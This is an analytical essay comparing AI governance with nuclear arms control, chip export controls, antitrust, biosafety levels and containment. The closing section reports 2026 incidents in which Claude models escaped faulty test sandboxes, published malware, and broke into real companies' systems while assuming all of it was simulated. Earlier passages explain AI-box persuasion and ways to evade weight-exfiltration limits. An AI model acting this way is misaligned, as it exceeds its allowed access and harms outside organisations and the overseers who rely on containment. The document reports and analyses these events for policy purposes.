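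The Manhattan Project also began with a mistaken belief. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany was building a bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler had decided against a crash programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that they were right to go ahead given what they knew, but that the American project also gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal, which helped it build its own bomb sooner.

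The comparison fits AI badly in several ways. The Manhattan Project had one customer and one product, and a test in the desert showed that it worked. AI companies sell to the public and release a new model every few months. Money is also less of a problem. The project took 0.4% of American output in 1944, equivalent to roughly $125 billion a year today. American companies already spend more than that on data centres, so a state programme would mainly add secrecy and government control.

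Secrecy is the best argument for a state project. Arbel and Tokson describe AI models in private, networked data centres as easier targets than nuclear secrets in government facilities, and a state project could defend them much better. But Katzke and Futerman argue that any project on the necessary scale would be visible to China and Russia, which might sabotage or attack it if they thought it would make their nuclear deterrents useless. They also doubt that American democracy would survive if a small group controlled a system that powerful. Secrecy would make such control harder to prevent, because the public and most of Congress couldn't examine the work.

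Gibbons (2026), a political scientist, criticises nuclear analogies in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* but accepts one parallel. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies likewise decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, though. A bomb kills when someone uses it as intended, while much of the danger from a released model comes from what strangers later do with it. Gibbons concludes that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a crash programme would give it less.

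Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more broadly to such comparisons. He thinks people turn to history when they are uncertain and choose stories with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that the West survived and a Cold War that it won. The Manhattan Project is attractive for the same reason. Americans who invoke it know that their country built the bomb first and that the bomb worked as its makers expected, but neither outcome is certain with superintelligence.

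### A slowdown as collusion

In a commercial race, slowing down together can be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law and made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow AI development.

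Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on a single day. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded in support. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

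The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies determine how safe it is. So he shares much of Amodei's fear but draws the opposite conclusion about who should act on it.

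The suit looks weak on its facts. American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and four executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily made one. The legal worry behind the suit is more serious. Amodei had written that, because of antitrust law, the government should mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, the threat that a rival will race in response can keep a company from speeding up. Economists explain secret price-fixing in much the same way, with a price war as the threat. An outsider might find it hard to tell a safety pact from a cartel, particularly if the companies slowing down also lead the market.

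Anthropic can legally delay its own training, as it has done. But holding back alone is the worst outcome for a company in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The companies could avoid that outcome by promising each other to slow down, but the subscribers say such a promise is illegal. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would remove the antitrust problem, though only for companies under its jurisdiction.

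## Arms control and the comparison with nuclear weapons

A limit that binds AI companies in more than one country would need a treaty, and people who want one usually take nuclear arms control as their model. Gibbons thinks this comparison has prevailed over the fifty or so others tried. It leads people to favour inspections, stockpile counts and agreed ceilings, which have worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties are only part of the reason, since many countries never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's.

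### What nuclear arms control depends on

Arms control treaties limit things that inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026. A missile is big, takes months to build and exists in one place at a time, so a count stays roughly right until the next inspection.

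A bomb also needs material that is hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. Raising the share takes long rows of centrifuges. Making plutonium, the alternative, takes a reactor and a chemical plant. A country with excellent physicists but none of this equipment can't build a bomb.

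Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, track nuclear material by comparing a country's records with their own measurements. They also seal containers, install cameras, and wipe surfaces for dust that shows how far someone has enriched uranium. The agency treats a discrepancy as significant if it reaches 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough for a first bomb.

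Arms control works only if governments want it to. American and Soviet leaders signed their main treaties once each country could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could expect to win by building more weapons.

| What arms control needs | Nuclear weapons | Closest match in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Missiles, bombers, warheads | Advanced chips and data centres | A model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy |
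| A scarce material | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a model needs |
| Inspection | Weighing, seals, cameras, dust samples | Checks on chips and training records | The same chip does banned and permitted work |
| Shared interest | Fear of nuclear war | Fear of losing control of AI | Governments disagree about how likely that is |

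### What researchers take from the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They deal with four problems:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** These studies cover the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. Toby Ord, for example, looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI company can't count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the last minute, because rivals would be close behind.
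- **Strategy between rival states.** This group borrows ideas about deterrence, and includes the proposal to deter a rival by threatening to sabotage its data centres.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Here researchers discuss the IAEA, non-proliferation and verification.
- **Safety rules at home.** This newer group looks at how governments regulate nuclear power stations, and who pays after an accident.

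Many critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help, because AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead it, and software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful in three ways. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. It can also show which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI. Finally, it makes bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy.

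The argument about warnings is the most convincing. Someone who asks why inspectors can find enriched uranium will see what inspectors of AI would lack. But this benefit comes from working out the analogy feature by feature, which most politicians who compare AI with the bomb do not do. The argument about bold proposals also applies to proposals Hatz may not have in mind, since the same history encourages people who want a new Manhattan Project. Because Hatz included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations, the review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison but weaker evidence that it improves their recommendations.

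### An inspectorate for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. Researchers have since discussed the idea so often that Hatz treats it as the leading institutional model, but most works that examine it stress its limits.

One objection is that the IAEA can't enforce its own findings. In 1992 its inspectors noticed that North Korea's plutonium didn't match the country's declaration. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had fourteen years between the finding and the test in which to act. An AI inspectorate would also depend on governments to enforce its findings, but a company that breaks a limit on training could finish its model within months.

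The time needed to set up such an institution is also a problem. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it opened in July 1957, which was quick for diplomacy. In the same amount of time, AI went from the first release of ChatGPT to models that break into companies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but spreads so much more easily that treaties may be too slow. It calls for governance that works at "software speed".

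Supporters can reply that an agency doesn't have to copy the IAEA or begin with all its powers. Several works in Hatz's review propose combining functions from different bodies, such as inspections from the IAEA and shared scientific assessments from the UN's climate panel. An agency that began by keeping a register of large data centres would be useful before anyone had agreed on a limit. The lack of agreement about the danger is harder to overcome. Governments that debated atomic energy in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas the attack on Hugging Face alarmed many people but killed nobody.

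### The Baruch Plan and the non-proliferation bargain

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. Under his plan, no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up, and the plan failed.

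Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The United States alone would have had bombs during the transition and known how to build them afterwards. They infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The warning is sensible, but a fairer plan might also have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

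The order of the steps would be even more awkward for AI. Inspectors could watch the United States take a bomb apart, but they couldn't confirm that a company had deleted a model, because one hidden copy of the weights could restore it. A freeze on training would leave the leading side with the best existing model, and the other side would have to trust it not to use that model to get further ahead.

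The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had more modest aims. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to nuclear power, and IAEA inspections checked that they complied. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. They see no similar basis for an AI treaty until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

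Two proposals adapt this bargain. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits widely and jointly deny essential inputs to countries that don't join. The obvious complaint, which critics also make about the nuclear treaty, is that a club of rich countries would decide what everyone else may have.

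Most countries accepted an unequal nuclear treaty because it also restrained their neighbours, and they might accept an unequal AI treaty for the same reason. But the nuclear states could share useful material without sharing dangerous material, because fuel with 4% uranium-235 runs a power station and can't explode. AI doesn't allow this separation, since a model that finds security flaws for a bank's defenders can also find them for an attacker.

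The nearest equivalent to supplying reactor fuel is offering access to a model on its developer's servers, where the company keeps the weights and can refuse some requests. Countries that used the model this way would depend on the supplier, and the American government has already used export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models. Countries that noticed may prefer the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, since no treaty could recall a model after its release.

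### Chips in the place of uranium

If inspectors can't track AI models, they might be able to track chips instead. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that people can count and withhold. The supply is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

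The number of chips that a limit has to catch follows from simple arithmetic. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines frontier models as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 manages in a large training run. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations:

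chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

With cooling and networking, these chips would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes and hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, it drops to a ninth in two years, and about 3,200 chips are enough. They would draw about 4.5 megawatts, no more than a large factory. Someone willing to wait 300 days instead of 100 would need fewer than 1,100 chips.

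Threefold is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range from five to fourteen. The range makes a big difference to an inspector:

| Time for the computing needed to halve | Fall per year | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after four years |
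|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | About 8,800 | About 2,700 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | About 3,600 | About 450 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | About 1,000 | About 40 |

The true rate may now be faster than the estimate, which uses data only up to 2023. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, which would leave about 1,800 chips after two years. METR has since measured a sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, though the loss figures don't separate better algorithms from more computing.

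On the other hand, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that small hidden projects may gain less than the averages imply. They found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations that save more computing on larger models, and that progress was much slower for small models. If that still holds, a cheat with 1,000 chips can't assume it will get the same savings as the frontier companies.

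The amount of uranium needed for a bomb can't keep falling this way, because a lump below the critical mass loses too many neutrons through its surface for a chain reaction to grow. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and later designs needed less, but designers can't keep cutting the amount by two-thirds every year. So the IAEA can use the same thresholds for decades, while a limit on chips would need constant revision.

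Enriching uranium became easier over time. The first American plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers in some of the largest buildings in the world. Centrifuges do the same work with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity, and Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009. This change is probably the best nuclear precedent for falling chip requirements in AI. Inspection remained possible, but it came to require much more intrusion and intelligence work, and the adjustment took decades.

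Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their comparison, as Hatz notes. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They reply that they are borrowing the logic of controlling an input, which doesn't require chips to resemble uranium in every way. A limit on chips can be worthwhile even if it only causes delay. New abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, so monitoring those runs gives governments time to prepare before smaller groups gain the same abilities.

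But governments can also use the scarcity of chips to win the race, and then it stops being common ground. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best American chip it may buy, as it tries to develop its own chips. He thinks China is many years behind. Export controls give China a stronger reason to catch up, and if it does, a treaty will also need the cooperation of Chinese chipmakers. The controls would also make any American offer to limit chips look rather like the Baruch Plan.

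### Checking what the chips did

Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for, since a data centre that predicts the weather might contain the same hardware as one that trains a dangerous model. Arms inspectors faced a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. American inspectors lived near the factory at Votkinsk for years and could X-ray the canisters that left it. Alan Hickey, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concludes from this that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart.

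Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how this might work for training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it held. An inspector would pick some chips and read their fingerprints. The developer would then have to produce a record of a training run that accounts for those fingerprints, and the inspector would repeat small parts of the run to check the record. If the developer had faked it, the repeated parts would not match.

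Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 3,200 of them for a banned run. An inspector who tests 100 at random has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 3,200 (1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰). If the company has a million chips and misuses the same number, the chance falls to 27%, and the inspector needs to test about 935 to raise it to 95%.

Random testing cannot catch chips that nobody declared. Nuclear inspections had a similar gap. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret bomb programme, some of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting. Governments responded by giving the agency wider powers, but the new rules took until 1997. Shavit's method also suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which much of the chips' work is generating answers and so closely resembles serving customers.

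Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the most detailed case for optimism. Baker studied how verification worked in three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that the problems of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors managed successfully. This would require engineers to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets. Governments would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with legal powers to close the gaps quickly once they have the will.

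Baker's conclusion applies to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it holds only as long as development requires them. It was published in 2023, and most of the preparations have yet to be made. Even so, the advice to start with an incomplete system is sound, because if Iraq's neighbours had waited for perfect inspections, the country would have had no inspectors.

### A ceiling on training

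The strictest proposals would cap the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to register them and accept monitoring.

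At the rate in the earlier calculation, a hidden group with 16 chips would take about five years to reach that ceiling. But if the computing needed fell threefold a year, three years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in 67 days, so a group that looks harmless now could become dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. This is by far the hardest part to enforce, because ideas for such algorithms can come from someone with a notebook and a few chips, and many of the people who have them now work alongside AI agents that have them too.

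Supporters answer that a ban wouldn't require governments to monitor all private research. They argue that fairly few experts could advance the frontier, and that banning such work from companies, universities and journals would slow it a great deal even if some continued in private. They may be right about the slowdown, but a ban would also greatly hold back useful AI, because algorithms that make dangerous models cheaper also make useful ones cheaper. Countries would accept that loss only if they thought superintelligence was likely to kill everyone.

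An inspector can check a ceiling on operations from the hardware without testing the model, an advantage over the perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed for companies. But the ceiling is an even cruder measure of danger, because a small model that learns from a bigger model's answers can become much more capable than its own training budget suggests.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals will trust a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country appeared close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by hacking it to spoil a training run, and could go as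 far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no country would try to build such an AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already more or less the situation, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

Nuclear deterrence was most stable when each side had missiles that could survive an attack, such as those on submarines, because then nobody gained from striking first. MAIM differs in an important way, since it works only while each side's data centres are vulnerable. A country that buries its data centres or spreads them out weakens the threat against it and gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly reply that a data centre that uses as much power as a city is difficult to bury. As with a treaty, this protection weakens if the number of chips needed falls.

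The other difficulty is timing, because a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other, whereas a radar operator can see missiles coming. Suppose that one in twenty of a rival's large runs is a real bid for dominance, and that spies classify each run correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, they would raise the alarm over 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

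A false alarm matters less if the response is only to corrupt some files. This is the best argument for MAIM, because mild sabotage gives governments an option between doing nothing and going to war. But mild sabotage also achieves less. A company with good backups might lose only a few weeks, and its government would then have a reason to sabotage the other side's projects in return. Bombing a data centre would cause a longer delay, but nobody could be confident that a nuclear-armed country wouldn't treat it as an act of war.

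MAIM also deters only people who know they are racing for dominance, so it gives no protection against a well-meaning developer that loses control of its model. Fear of sabotage could even make companies more secretive about such an accident, since admitting it would reveal to rivals how advanced the model was.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have agreed to talk about it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations. President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the outcomes, which include a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel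 for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. One model is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could name triggers just as plainly, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system in the other country.

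Even a clear rule would depend on what governments know. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, an American official on the phone might have had nothing useful to say until OpenAI came forward. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the American and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That seems right, because the first reports are likely to be ambiguous.

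In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises his plans). Research by Jeffrey Ding, whom Hatz also reviews, suggests that this will be harder than it sounds. Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing AI tests carries a similar risk, since a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid also contains instructions for attacking one.

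Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". By his account, as reported by AsiaOne, no major operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for AI to always remain under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

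A promise to keep humans in control is very weak as arms control. It doesn't limit anything that can be counted, and an inspector couldn't tell from outside whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or just pressed a button. Such promises can still help because they give officers a reason to object to a fully automatic system, and they are easy to keep while commanders want to stay in charge anyway.

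A limit on AI development looks much further off. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's report of Bessent's speech (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global regulation of AI. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. So far the two governments have copied the hotline from nuclear diplomacy, but they have not agreed to limit AI development.

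### Which threats a treaty addresses

An arms control treaty addresses competition between states better than it addresses any other threat. If governments can see that a rival's large data centres are keeping to a limit, they have less reason to let their own developers skip safety tests. A shared limit would also apply to companies in both countries, which a US antitrust waiver could not achieve. A treaty would help with sudden loss of control mainly by delaying the most capable models, and would help more if researchers used the delay to learn how to control them.

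A cap on new training does less to prevent misuse, because someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers can use a model that already exists. A treaty that also restricted the release of weights could keep future models away from people trying to make a pathogen, as long as every country with a capable developer joined. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any banned training run, because governments and companies could replace most of their staff with AI systems that every inspector had approved.

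Arms control also leaves a gap for accidents inside laboratories that obey the treaty. OpenAI could have respected a limit on chips and still tested its agents without the usual monitoring. The limit would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if it had been low enough to rule out the model itself. Nuclear arms control had the same gap. No arms treaty forbade the safety test that led to the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted a separate convention on reporting nuclear accidents. An AI accident produces no fallout, so other countries may learn of it only if the laboratory reports it or their own systems come under attack.

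## Pandemics, containment and public health

Public health officials plan for accidents and natural outbreaks as well as attacks, so their methods address some dangers that an arms treaty does not cover. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that preventing AI from causing human extinction should be a global priority, along with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among the signatories.

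The statement compares how much these dangers matter. It leaves open whether AI would spread like a disease and what anyone should do about it. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. If the statement had named a remedy, fewer people would probably have signed it. Pandemics are also a literal part of the threat. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, included AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics in his list of routes to disaster, as Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

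People who compare AI with disease may be picturing a laboratory leak or an epidemic, and the two call for different remedies. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ weapons programme, later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started work without replacing it. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so a working filter would have been enough to protect the city. In 1978 smallpox had escaped from a laboratory at Birmingham's medical school and infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. Because smallpox spreads between people, officials traced hundreds of people, vaccinated them and quarantined the closest contacts. Parker died, but only her mother caught the disease from her.

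### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Biologists sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on these in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks.

| Level | Typical germ in a biosafety laboratory | Type of model in Anthropic's 2023 policy | Security for the weights |
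|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | A chess program, or a language model from 2018 | None |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Early but unreliable signs of dangerous abilities, as in Claude 2 | Enough to stop opportunistic thieves |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy itself unaided | Enough to stop most criminals and make theft expensive for states |
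| 4 | Ebola virus | Left for later | Left for later |

The policy separated *deployment risks*, which come from people using a model, from *containment risks*, which come from merely having one. A thief might steal the weights, for example, or the model might escape while its developer was using it internally. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet the containment standard for the next level.

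Anthropic admitted a weakness in the comparison, since level 4 germs already exist but nobody had built the systems that the higher AI levels were for. Another weakness is that a model can gain abilities after training, while a germ's dangers stay fairly stable. The policy tried to allow for this by counting among a model's abilities anything it could do after extra training at less than 1% of the original training cost.

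In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels now describe only the protections that existing models have. Level 3 protections include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, checks on trusted users who get exemptions, and tighter security. Anthropic found its fixed list of precautions for more capable models too rigid and replaced it with the idea that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its system is safe. This version took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

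Anthropic made the biggest change in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains the company's reasoning: if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would be expensive. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy as more honest, partly because later versions of the old one had let Anthropic relax its precautions if a competitor did not match them. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

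A rival's carelessness weakens the case for containment more for some threats than for others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so the risk depends largely on the least careful company. But each company that might lose control of a model adds a separate risk, just as a leaky laboratory is no safer because another one leaks too. Anthropic's 2023 policy took roughly this view, allowing the company to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous.

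On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its new policy's threshold for automated research, defined as AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based this on the models it expects to build, not on those it has. Once the threshold is met, the policy requires Anthropic to log and analyse all critical development work and to pursue ambitious security research, but not to stop. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

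A company can pause without having promised to, though it can resume whenever it likes. A pause in releases reduces deployment risks, because outsiders can't misuse a model they don't have. It does little to reduce containment risks if staff keep using the model internally.

### Boxes and weights

The strictest form of containment is *boxing*, which means running an AI on a computer with no network connection and letting it communicate only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. Sceptics doubted that the person at the screen would keep the AI contained. From 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who had resolved not to let him out. By his account, he won three games out of five. The games show that a person guarding the box can be persuaded to open it, but he never published the conversations, and five games with volunteers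 from his own circle prove little about trained staff.

Boxing an AI also makes it less useful. An AI that can't send anything out is fully contained but useless, and every answer that people act on affects the world outside. Boxing therefore suits tests better than products. Developers now call a boxed environment a *sandbox*. They usually build it from software on a machine with other connections, so how well it contains the AI depends on its settings.

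Guarding the weights is a more limited task, and their size helps because large files take longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the developer limits the outgoing connection to a million bits a second, the same theft takes about 93 days, and the thief has to go unnoticed all that time. Anthropic began to use such limits in 2025. A thief could get around them by using several connections at once or by compressing the file.

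Other protections concern people. Anthropic (2026) describes plans under which nobody would have permanent access to the weights, several people would have to approve each temporary use, and fake weights would act as bait for intruders. Since May 2025, however, the level 3 standard has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger it was guarding against, many people getting unfiltered help with weapons, was more likely to come from a trick that defeats the filters than from a theft. That argument makes sense for weapons but is less reassuring if the worry is a spy working for a rival state, who needs to steal the model only once.

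RAND has defined five levels of security for AI model weights. The fourth is meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic now recommends it for the industry at certain thresholds instead of promising to reach it alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the fifth level isn't currently possible.

Security measures can't contain a model once its weights are public. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies remained available. The copies work as well as the original, and the developer doesn't know who has them. People who have the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

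A leak is purely a loss, but a deliberate release has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. The case for caution is that a developer can't take back a model after releasing it, but can still release a withheld one later. That is a good reason to delay release until defenders have had time to use the model's abilities, though not necessarily to withhold it forever.

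### Claude on the open internet

In 2026 several Claude models reached outside systems from tests that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic describes four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open, so people were relying on a missing barrier, as they had with the filter in Sverdlovsk. Anthropic earlier attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner.

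The models behaved differently once they were outside:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
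- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts, then realised that they were real and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as failures of containment, since the models kept writing that everything was simulated. Researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

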